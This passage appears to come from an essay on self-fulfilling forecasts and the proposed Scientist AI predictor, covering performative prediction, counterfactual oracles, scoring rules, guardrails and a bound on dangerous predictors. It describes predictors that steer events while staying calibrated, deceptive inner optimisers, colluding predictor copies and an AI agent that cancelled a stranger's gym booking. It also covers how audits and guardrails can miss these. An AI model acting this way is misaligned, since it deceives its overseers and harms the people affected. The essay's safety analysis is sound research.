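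The last option is to stop asking questions and read the network's knowledge directly. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that a capable AI's world model should be the easiest part of it to interpret, because every other part has to use the world model, which therefore needs a consistent format. If researchers could find the network's representation of the diamond, they could score plans by the diamond itself instead of the camera image. They could also keep only the world model and discard the rest, including any inner planner. The extracted model could not grow by itself, but people could study it for new insights.

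Current networks may not store their knowledge this neatly. The essay cites an experiment where researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then wrote about the tower as if it were in Rome, but did not mention it when asked about Rome, so its facts about the city were apparently not all stored in one place. The essay suggests that this may change as systems become more capable.

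Reading the knowledge directly would address camera tampering, but it would not restrict planning. One of the essay's suggestions is to write a general search program that runs on the extracted world model. The search itself would probably be fairly simple, according to the essay. Anyone with a copy of the model could do the same, running as many queries as their computers could handle.

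## Predictions that change the events they predict

A predictor can affect events without anyone searching over actions, if people read its forecasts and react. For example, a lender that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. The idea is older than machine learning. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), the sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a run on a bank.

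### A bank run with two stable forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, put numbers on a bank run. A newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The real probability is then

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

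The table applies this formula to several forecasts. As before, a lower Brier score is better.

| Published forecast | Real chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 50% | 47.6% | 0.250 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 70% | 71.8% | 0.203 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecast that is still right after people have reacted to it is a fixed point. Here the fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 per cent, but 60 per cent is unstable. If the AI repeatedly corrects its forecast to match the real chance, a forecast that starts slightly below 60 per cent falls to 10, and one that starts slightly above rises to 90.

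The forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent are equally accurate, with the same Brier score, but the bank probably survives if the forecast is 10 per cent and probably fails if it is 90 per cent. Accuracy can't determine which forecast to publish, so the choice depends on something else, such as where training happened to start.

An AI that optimized only its score would instead announce that a run was certain. The announcement would cause a panic, which would make the event so predictable that the gain in score would outweigh the penalty for an error of 5.4 percentage points.

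Perdomo and colleagues have names for these two kinds of solution. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that arise when people use it, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible performative risk, which is

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on the data that arise when θ is in use.

Even when only one forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the probability that results from publishing it, another forecast can score better. In a simplified version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's chance of heads is 70 per cent plus a tenth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50 per cent. The only fixed point is 72.2 per cent, with an expected Brier score of 0.2006 (lower is better). A forecast of 75 per cent raises the chance of heads only to 72.5 per cent, but its expected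 score is 0.2000, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin slightly more predictable.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities, equivalent to about seven percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The simulations used toy models with linear reactions, so this figure is only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

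Stability isn't always good either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods for finding stable models converge on the model with the highest performative risk.

### Steering with accurate forecasts

Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a predictor could steer events without ever being wrong. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor publishes the probability that the next step will be to the right, and any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent becomes the true probability. The predictor could forecast 75 per cent whenever the marker is below +10 and 25 per cent whenever it is above. Starting from zero, the marker would reach +10 after about 20 steps on average and then stay nearby. An auditor who checked the forecasts against the results would find them perfectly calibrated.

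*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that predictors can shape the data even when no efficient test can distinguish their predictions from the real outcomes. To detect this influence, an auditor would have to ask what would have happened under a different forecast.

A language model's preferences could influence events in this way. In the coin-flip experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred. Its forecast could not affect a real coin, so the bias made it less accurate. But if either of two forecasts would come true once made, the same bias could determine which one the model gives without making it less accurate.

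### Whether training selects forecasts for their effects

A forecast can influence events even if training never rewarded it for doing so. When a weather service predicts a storm, people stay away from beaches, though nobody adjusted the model to keep them away. It would be more worrying if training rewarded forecasts for how readers responded to them.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, explored this question in a 2019 story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a machine that predicts almost anything. An intern argues that the machine will have to choose among several self-fulfilling predictions. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's answers towards what people have observed, so the answers might cycle instead of settling on a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where a trader can profit by betting on a surprising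 event and then causing it. Demski did not intend any of the characters to be entirely right, and which is closest depends on how the machine learns.

The essay *Partial Agency* explains why ordinary gradient training does little to reward manipulation. Suppose a network could answer one question slightly worse, raising its loss by 0.05, to make the next question easier and lower the loss there by 0.30. The gradient on the first question discourages the manipulation. The gradient on the second reinforces whatever took advantage of the easier question, but gives no special credit to what made it easier. Reinforcement learning that credits answers with later rewards would count the net improvement of 0.25 and so reinforce the manipulation.

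This protection is imperfect, because the same weights might both create the easy question and exploit it. An inner optimiser could also coordinate its answers across questions. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai added that the argument does not cover tampering with the current question. An inner optimiser whose goal was a low recorded loss might overwrite the stored answer once it had learned enough about the computer. One reply was that such a goal requires a complicated model of the computer, so training would probably find simpler goals first. The dispute resembles the one about Cohen and Hutter's Model M, and depends on how much the network learns about its own hardware.

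### A learner that stops predicting falls

Even gradient training can produce self-fulfilling forecasts if people act on a model's predictions while it is still learning. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes imagines investors who secretly watch a network's predictions about share prices. They buy shares when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall.

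Suppose every share has a 50 per cent chance of rising if the investors don't buy it and a 90 per cent chance if they do. They buy whenever the network's forecast is above 50 per cent. If the network gives a share a 30 per cent chance of rising, training on the results will raise that forecast towards 50. Once the forecast drifts slightly above 50, the investors start to buy, and further training raises it towards 90. Eventually the network stops predicting falls. This happens without the gradient passing through the investors' decisions, and the network does not need to model the investors.

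Byrnes suggests three ways to prevent this. People could wait to use the network until it has finished learning, then switch learning off. They could look at its forecasts but not act on them in ways that affect its later data. Or they could give the network a record of what they saw and did, so that it learns that shares rise when investors buy them.

Telling the network that investors act on its forecasts corrects its model of the market, but also gives it evidence that its outputs affect the world, as in Model M. It also leaves two self-consistent forecasts for the next share. A forecast of 50 per cent would be correct because nobody would buy, and a forecast of 90 per cent would be correct because investors would buy and raise the chance to 90 per cent.

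The table compares ways of training a predictor.

| Training set-up | Effect on forecasts that influence events |
|---|---|
| Gradient training on text that already exists | No direct reward for influence |
| Forecasts that nobody sees until after scoring | No direct reward for influence |
| People act on forecasts, and the results become training data | Forecasts may drift towards a fixed point, which may be harmful |
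| Developers keep whichever version scores best on live questions | Selects forecasts that make events easier to predict |
| Reinforcement learning on the total score over many live questions | Also rewards early answers that make later questions easier |

In the third case, retraining may not settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges quickly if the loss function is smooth and curves strongly enough, and if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. In the coin example, where the prediction has only a weak influence on the outcome, each round of retraining cuts the distance to the fixed point to a tenth.

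*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that retraining has also reached stable points with neural networks. Developers can make the process steadier by adding a penalty for large changes between rounds, but this does not make the stable point a good one for the people affected.

Many small forecasters can have an effect similar to that of gradient training. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market settles close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight, because no trader can gain much by moving the market's forecast. Their result covers only influence through the forecast, so it doesn't rule out the economist's worry in Demski's story that a trader might act directly to make a bet come true.

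### Scoring only unread answers

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a counterfactual oracle, which learns only from answers that nobody reads. After the oracle answers, a random draw determines whether people may see the answer. If the answer stays hidden, a program later scores it against what happened. If people see the answer, the oracle receives no score, so training cannot reward it for influencing them.

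Suppose the bank has a 20 per cent chance of a run if the newspaper publishes nothing. The oracle learns to answer 20 per cent, because that is correct whenever its answer stays sealed. If the newspaper then publishes "20 per cent", the formula gives a real chance of 15.8 per cent. The oracle's answer is correct only for the case in which nobody reads it. Such an answer is often useful, since a government may well want to know how bad an epidemic would be without a warning. But it is little help to a depositor who wants to know what will happen now that everyone has read the forecast.

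The method is also slow. If one answer in a hundred stays sealed, 10,000 questions provide only 100 scores, and a ten-year forecast has to stay sealed for ten years. Byrnes adds that the oracle might influence the world through an unnoticed side channel even when nobody reads its answer. Because the answers people read are never scored, their safety depends on the oracle treating them like the sealed ones. An oracle that had its own goals and could tell the two apart could be honest in the sealed answers and dishonest in the ones people read. Training on existing text removes the need for random draws, but the oracle would still need to forecast events that have not happened.

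### Changing the scoring rule

Developers might instead keep the forecasts public and change the score to reward honesty. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is possible for questions with two outcomes if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast influences the event. Developers can then choose how much error to accept and find a scoring rule whose best-scoring forecast stays within that error.

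The rules in their proof are exponential, so the penalty for the same mistake varies enormously with the true probability. One such rule, steep enough for the bank run, would lead the AI to announce 91.5 per cent when the real chance was 90.9. But it would penalise an error at 90 per cent more than 10³⁴ times as heavily as the same error at 10 per cent, so training a network on this score would do almost nothing to correct its errors at low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

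The rule above also favours one of the fixed points. It pushes the AI towards predicting a run, while the opposite rule would push it towards the 10 per cent forecast. Whoever chose the rule would therefore help to determine whether the bank survived, perhaps without realising it.

With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, even if the forecast only weakly influences the outcome. Most useful questions have more than two outcomes. Splitting them into yes-or-no questions might not help, since the answer to one could affect the outcome of another.

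Oesterheld and colleagues find it more promising to stop rewarding the forecast for its effects. Training can hold fixed the probabilities that result from a forecast, adjust the forecast to match them, then measure the new probabilities and repeat. If this process converges, it reaches a fixed point, where the forecast matches the probabilities it produces, and it doesn't favor more predictable fixed points. Which one it reaches depends on the starting forecast, so the final forecast may be honest and still lead to a bank run.

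### Making predictors compete

Forecasts can also change events by changing someone's decision. Suppose a clinic asks a predictor how well two drugs work and prescribes whichever one is forecast to work better. Drug X cures 60 per cent of patients and drug Y cures 5 per cent. If the predictor is scored only on the drug the clinic prescribes, it scores better when the clinic chooses Y, because Y almost always fails and its results are easier to predict. With honest forecasts, the clinic prescribes X and the predictor's expected Brier score is 0.24. If the predictor falsely reports that X cures only 4 per cent, the clinic prescribes Y and the expected score improves to 0.05.

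Rubi Hudson, one of Oesterheld's co-authors, proposed having two predictors compete, each scored on how much it beats the other. Suppose the clinic believes the higher forecast for each drug. If both predictors lie about X, the clinic prescribes Y and neither beats the other. If one tells the truth, the clinic prescribes X, and the honest predictor scores 0.24 while the liar scores 0.55. Steering the clinic towards a drug whose outcome is easy to predict no longer helps, because it makes prediction easier for both.

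This works if each predictor has enough information to expose the other's errors and aims only to maximize its score. Two copies of a network with the same hidden goal might tie deliberately to get the clinic to prescribe Y. Competition also doesn't resolve the bank run case, because the predictors tie whether they both predict 10 per cent or both predict 90.

### Choosing which forecast to publish

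Scientist AI separates predicting the effects of a forecast from choosing which forecast to publish. Bengio and colleagues treat publication as an intervention, just as Ortega and colleagues treat a model's own actions. The published number therefore changes the predictor's estimate of what readers will do next, but not its estimate of the bank's condition before publication.

The predictor can answer a separate question about each possible forecast, and the scaffold looks for one that satisfies

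q = P(run, if the newspaper publishes q).

The effects of publication never serve as a training signal for the same predictor, in line with consequence-invariant training. Later observations can enter the data for a new predictor, but only as ordinary records. A simple version of the scaffold might be:

```
for each possible forecast q:
    result(q) = P(run | the newspaper publishes q)
keep every q for which result(q) = q
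publish the remaining q with the lowest predicted harm
```

In the bank example, the program's third line keeps 10, 60 and 90 per cent, and its last line publishes 10. Bengio and colleagues explicitly permit such a choice if it follows audited criteria, which may include a lower predicted probability of harm. The choice is still outcome search as defined here, because the program selects a text for its predicted results. But the objective is visible, and choosing one of three options is only 1.6 bits of selection.

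The newspaper has no neutral option, even if it refuses to consider the effects of its forecast. Choosing at random between the two stable forecasts would make the chance of a run 50 per cent on average. Publishing nothing would leave the chance at 20 per cent, twice what it would be if the newspaper published the 10 per cent forecast.

Sometimes no forecast is consistent with the probability it brings about. Suppose a regulator rescues the bank whenever the forecast chance of a run is above 50 per cent, and the rescue reduces the actual chance to 5 per cent. Without a rescue, the chance is 80 per cent. A forecast of 80 brings a rescue and a forecast of 5 does not, so both are wrong by 75 points. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold publish a forecast that approximately minimises this mismatch. Here the forecast with the smallest mismatch is exactly 50 per cent, which does not trigger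 a rescue and is wrong by 30 points. A forecast of 80 would be less accurate but would probably save the bank. The scaffold's designers would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a better outcome, or have the scaffold withhold the forecast.

Selection can be much stronger when answers are longer. If a report contains twenty separate forecasts, each with two consistent values, there are 1,048,576 consistent reports. Ranking them by their predicted effects and choosing the best applies 20 bits of selection, about as much as picking one plan from a million. Every forecast in the chosen report could still be accurate, so checking accuracy would not show what effects the report was chosen to have on its readers. An auditor would have to examine the ranking as carefully as any other planner's objective.

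Operators could avoid this choice by publishing forecasts only where there is a single fixed point and its results are acceptable, as Oesterheld and colleagues suggest. There is exactly one fixed point if changing the forecast by one point always changes the real probability by less than some fixed fraction of a point. The bank does not meet this condition, because near 60 per cent each extra point in the forecast adds about 1.2 points to the chance of a run. Checking the condition elsewhere would require knowing how people would react to forecasts not yet published.

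## Scientist AI, a proposed predictor without goals

Scientist AI is a design for a predictor that gains nothing from the effects of its answers. Its designers would have a scaffold that people can audit decide what to look up and choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. They claim that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, and they offer a theorem in support.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues introduced Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that an AI agent threatens human control only if it combines intelligence, the means to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, can act only by giving probabilities, and is intended to have no goals. They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another that the evidence does not require. A program that learns to sort X-rays by minimising ordinary prediction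 error has no goal in this sense, but it acquires one if its engineers count each missed tumour as two errors.

The 2025 design has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an "inference machine" that uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page, although playing well takes a large neural network. The program AlphaGo surpassed people by training on games generated from the rules. Similarly, a world model could generate practice questions for the inference machine, which would then need less real data. People could use the system to help with research or to check the actions of other AI systems.

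### From a source to an answer

In the 2026 version of the design, Bengio and colleagues begin by rewriting the training data. If a leaflet claims that treatment C works, an ordinary language model would learn to write such sentences, whereas Scientist AI would learn from the statement "The manufacturer claimed in a leaflet of 3 March that C works", which is true whether or not C works. The designers call this a communication act. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes a true statement about who said it. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter the data as plain facts.

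The predictor can then distinguish between whether somebody will claim that C works and whether it does. Suppose C has an even chance of working, and manufacturers praise 95 per cent of the treatments that work and 90 per cent of those that don't. The leaflet's praise then raises the probability that C works from 50 to only 51 per cent. If an independent trial of C also has a positive result, and such trials have positive results for 80 per cent of the treatments that work and 10 per cent of those that don't, the probability rises to 89 per cent.

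Most text outside mathematics and science consists of claims, so the predictor might get little practice at judging facts. To prevent this, training must include the truth of each claim among the possible causes of someone making it. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be good explanations, since a single fact can account for reports from many hospitals. They give the conditions that the rewriting must meet, but they don't provide a program that does it.

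Asking about facts also avoids a problem with requests for excellent work, which can lead a predictor to imitate a misaligned author. A factual question is about the treatment, not a document that an author would write. But the predictor only gives probabilities for statements, so something else has to propose the treatment.

The predictor learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a prior on the data:

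P_n(statement) = P_0(statement | D_n).

P_0 is the prior, which favours causal world models with short descriptions, and D_n is a fixed set of n observations. The training objective J is zero if the predictor gives exactly these probabilities and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior and the data, though it may be wrong if either is poor.

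Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, but training does not require it in advance. The prior and the data give each theory a relative score. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed methods that train a network to generate theories in proportion to these scores. If three theories score 6, 3 and 1, the network should generate them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. Bengio and colleagues compare finding the good theories to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, and the network may still miss one altogether.

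For harder questions, a second trained component, the explainer, proposes hidden causes, and the predictor gives them probabilities. If the question is whether a patient will recover with treatment A, the explainer might propose that the bacteria are resistant to A. Suppose the predictor gives resistance a probability of 30 per cent, and the probability of recovery is 10 per cent if the bacteria are resistant and 60 per cent if they are not. The predicted probability of recovery is then 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45. People can read the proposed causes and follow the calculation.

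Finally, the scaffold uses a check called the guardrail to determine whether to release an answer. The scaffold's designers specify a harm H, and the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability p of H with and without the answer's release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of H, log(p/(1 − p)), by a threshold α or more. For example, if releasing an answer raised the probability of a poisoning from 1 to 1.5 per cent, the log odds would rise by 0.41, so a scaffold with α set to 0.1 would withhold it. The guardrail relies on the predictor's estimates of harm, so it fails if they are too low.

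### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Training is consequence-invariant if it does not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor for the actual, predicted or desired effects of people using its answers. Bengio and colleagues apply this condition to the objective, the rule for updating the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep.

The rule forbids reinforcement learning on readers' ratings, because a rating is an effect of the answer on the reader. It also forbids choosing the version that forecasts best once in use, and adding the results of a published forecast to the data during the same training run. Developers may train the predictor to forecast the effects of actions, including the effects of publishing its own answers, and may compare versions on fixed data. They may also train a later predictor on the results of published forecasts. A series of predictors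 trained this way could, however, drift towards a self-fulfilling forecast, as the network watched by investors did.

A formal version of the rule tests for favouritism by swapping possible futures. Let σ be any relabelling of the future that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow. Let σQ be the predictor Q with the same swap made throughout its questions. The objective must satisfy J(σQ) = J(Q), and training must satisfy

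ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}),

where ν is the probability that a training step turns one predictor into another. Training that favoured predictors whose answers led to heads would treat Q and σQ differently, and so break the rule.

On the number line, swapping left and right turns a predictor that steers the marker to +10 into one that steers it to −10, so a predictor that the swap leaves unchanged cannot steer it to either point. It could still steer the marker to zero, because the swap leaves zero in place. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the predictor's questions can express them. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse this, and they say that outsiders would find it difficult to check the formal rule from a system's behaviour.

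The rule also applies only to training, so the finished predictor may still make lopsided errors by accident. The theorem is about how likely those errors are to be dangerous.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

A predictor is dangerous, in the theorem's sense, if using it with the guardrail would raise the log odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with giving no answers at all. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into loss bands, each containing predictors with about the same loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks have random starting weights. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within any band. At every stage of training,

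probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| Loss band | Dangerous before training | Increase from training | Dangerous after training | Share of trained predictors in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 per billion | 1× | 20 per billion | 5% |
| Medium | 50 per billion | 4× | 200 per billion | 25% |
| Low | 10 per billion | 30× | 300 per billion | 70% |

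R_shell is 50 per billion and C_bad is 30, so the bound is 1,500 per billion, or 1.5 in a million. The actual probability is the average of the fourth column weighted by the fifth, which is 261 per billion. The bound is higher because it combines the largest share with the largest increase, although these occur in different bands.

The proof is little more than this averaging. The hard part is showing that both quantities are small. If training multiplied the dangerous share in the low band by 100 million, every predictor in that band would be dangerous, and the bound would be 5, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

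| Premise or result | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound holds for given values of C_bad and R_shell | Proved |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band (R_shell is small) | Argued |
| Training does not greatly increase their share (C_bad is small) | Argued |
| Training gets close to the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
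| The exact posterior is safe when used with the guardrail | Assumed |

The last assumption matters because small risks can accumulate. Suppose the scaffold releases 100 answers, each of which raises the log odds of H by 0.09, just below the threshold. If the increases add up, an initial probability of one in a million rises to 0.8 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving the whole deployment a risk budget.

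### Many errors with one cause

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, where H is severe harm to 100 healthy users. The chatbot would have to wear each user down gradually, and the predictor would have to misjudge perhaps 100 replies to each user. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000.

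This is meant only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But R_shell comes out so small almost entirely because the illustration does assume it. A predictor that had learned to trust any reply in a warm tone might misjudge all 10,000. If one predictor in a million had this fault, R_shell would be at least one in a million. An inner optimiser is a more worrying shared cause of errors, because a single objective could produce any number of errors that fit together.

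Bengio and colleagues reply that the cause of the errors does not matter, since only a tiny share of the predictors in a band will have errors in the places that would make them dangerous. They support this with a geometric argument. In the simplest case, a predictor's errors form an arrow that points in a random direction, in a space with one dimension for each independent way of being wrong. If 10,000 of a million dimensions concern safety, then on average 1 per cent of the squared error falls on those 10,000. If a predictor is dangerous only when at least 2 per cent falls there, the share of dangerous predictors is below 10^−850 by their formula.

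If errors tend to occur together, there are fewer independent dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, ten of which concern safety, the same formula gives a limit of 14 per cent. So the argument depends on how many independent ways a real network can be wrong, and the designers give no estimate. They say that the rarity could collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can differ greatly with little change in loss.

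The theorem is also meant only for harms that require many errors or very large ones. If approving one order for a dangerous virus would be enough to cause the harm, the argument from coordination gives little protection.

### A training process that favours search

C_bad could be large even if nobody rewards harm. Training for accurate prediction favors general search methods, because they help a network predict proofs, solutions to unfamiliar problems and the behavior of planners. If networks that use these methods are more likely to have their own goals, training will increase the share of dangerous predictors.

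Bengio and colleagues reply that training contains no signal about which predictors are dangerous. It responds to gradients, remaining errors and similar features, so it would increase the share of dangerous predictors only if these features happened to correlate with danger. They expect the logarithm of the factor of increase to grow with the number of errors a harm requires, not with the far larger number of possible questions. The increase could still be very large. If the factor's natural logarithm were 10,000, one for each error in the chatbot example, training could multiply the dangerous share by about 10^4,343. A starting share of 10^−20,000 would remain negligible, but one of 10^−850 would not.

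Their reply is fairly convincing for search that only calculates an answer, because nothing in training gives that search a goal about the world. It is less convincing for the deceptive planner that Hubinger and colleagues describe. That planner predicts accurately during training, so training can preserve it even without any signal about consequences.

The design makes deception harder in two ways. A fixed minimum share of the training questions must concern harm, so a predictor that regularly underestimates harm has a higher loss. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it would have to detect each opportunity to deceive from the question alone. However, the scaffold may include earlier questions in the context.

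A predictor might also make errors only in situations that training hardly ever samples. Suppose it answers 10,000 of a trillion equally weighted questions wrongly, and each wrong answer adds 5 to the loss on that question. Its average loss would rise by one twenty-millionth, which developers would be unlikely to notice. The safety argument would then rest entirely on such predictors being rare.

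### Knowledge that never becomes a statement

In the diamond-in-the-vault example, Scientist AI would treat "the camera recorded a diamond" and "the diamond is in the vault" as separate statements, and a scaffold could query it about the second. This works only if the predictor has learned to use the second statement to mean that the diamond is really there, and not, say, that an inspector would be convinced it is. Bengio and colleagues argue that a wrong meaning would be harder to reconcile with paraphrases, translations, measurements and other people's claims, and so would need a longer description. They treat this as an assumption for engineers to test.

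The network might also contain information that it never expresses as a statement. The explainer has to name the causes behind an answer, and the predictor has to give them consistent probabilities, so a false explanation should lead to contradictions that raise the loss. Bengio and colleagues accept that this does not fully solve the problem, because an inner optimiser could produce coherent explanations in general and still bias the few answers that matter for safety. They again rely on the bound to guard against that possibility.

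### A mistaken posterior

The theorem defines danger by the posterior rather than by what would actually happen. A predictor that recommends a toxic new solvent may therefore count as safe if the data contain no sign of the toxicity.

The malign prior, with its simulated broadcasters, would be an extreme case, and it is relevant here because Scientist AI's prior also favours short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues reply more generally that if a hidden malicious agent became the leading explanation of the data, people could discover this by asking the predictor about its explanations. The posterior would also give a high probability to the agent's harms, which would make the guardrail stricter. This seems right if the explanation includes the harm. But broadcasters who wanted people to follow false instructions would presumably also broadcast a future in which following them did no damage,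 so the estimate of harm might stay low.

### Whether anyone would choose it

Independent criticism has focused on reduced capability. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared the 2025 design with six other safety methods and assessed each for seven ways it could fail. In their assessment, Scientist AI avoids four of these, including deceptive alignment and dangerous generalisation from safety training, and they consider it one of the two most promising methods in theory. But they expect systems trained this way to be substantially less capable than ordinary language models for the foreseeable future. Companies would then have strong incentives to use something else, so Dung and Mai suggest that a publicly funded project would be better placed to build it.

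According to the Scientist AI paper, the design avoids deceptive alignment because deception requires agency. This assumes that the design succeeds in leaving agency out. The paper also says that agency may emerge naturally, perhaps almost inevitably, in sufficiently capable systems. Even a superintelligent chatbot that initially lacked agency might manipulate people into giving it more tools.

Bengio and colleagues argue that rewriting the data adds information and removes none. The predictor could therefore, in principle, match a language model at predicting the next word if asked how likely each possible word was to come next. They have not tested this. In 2025 they also argued that generated practice questions would let the inference machine keep improving with more computing power, without being limited by the supply of real data. However, the full design requires training from scratch,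 so developers could not start from their existing language models.

### What the designers leave out

The method for recovering next-word predictions would also let a user turn Scientist AI back into a text generator. Text sampled from it would again imitate human authors, including their goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude both misuse and the safety of agents that people build on the predictor from their argument.

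Bengio and colleagues described in 2025 how somebody could build such an agent, even inadvertently, by writing a program that repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent would do and then carries out the answers. The charity's search for a vaccine delivery plan would also work with Scientist AI, and the guardrail would block the bribe only if somebody had included bribery in H. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of Scientist AI to screen questions and answers, but they stress that technical measures are not enough without laws and international treaties.

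The 2026 argument also does not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, deliberate manipulation of the prior or the data, hostile queries, or interactions between several predictors. It assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, an assumption that a clinic with a dying patient could not make.

### What exists so far

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, still refer to Scientist AI's "design requirements" and report no working version. Bengio and several of the design's other authors are at LawZero, a Canadian organisation. The original plan included a quicker step of fine-tuning an existing language model to act as a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning a language model on rewritten data could provide evidence about the approach but would not meet the full design's requirements.

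Lu and Bengio present the predictor as one safeguard among several, because recent incidents also involved failures in the systems around the models. In one case, a configuration error connected test machines to the internet, and AI agents broke into three real organisations, partly through weak passwords. A predictor used as a guardrail seems better suited to another incident, first reported by ABC News. An Australian man asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the list. A guardrail could have forecast that result before the agent acted, if its designers had counted cancelling a stranger's booking as a harm.

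There is some evidence that existing models can do the necessary kind of reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested how closely language models follow Bayes' rule. Without written reasoning, the models violated it. Modern reasoning models calculated the posterior exactly when the problem had a single correct answer, and stayed consistent over more than ten data points. With tools, they also approximated posteriors too complex to calculate exactly. These results measure accuracy on set problems and do not show what a network trained only to approximate the posterior would contain.

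Bengio and colleagues describe how researchers could test the claim that R_shell is small. They would train many predictors from different random starting points, sort them into bands by loss, and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but a search that found none would be weak evidence for it. If researchers examined 1,000 predictors from one band and correctly judged all of them safe, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the dangerous share was below about 0.3 per cent. Low-loss bands are even harder to test, because R_shell concerns networks with random weights, which almost never predict well. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics to sample such rare cases.
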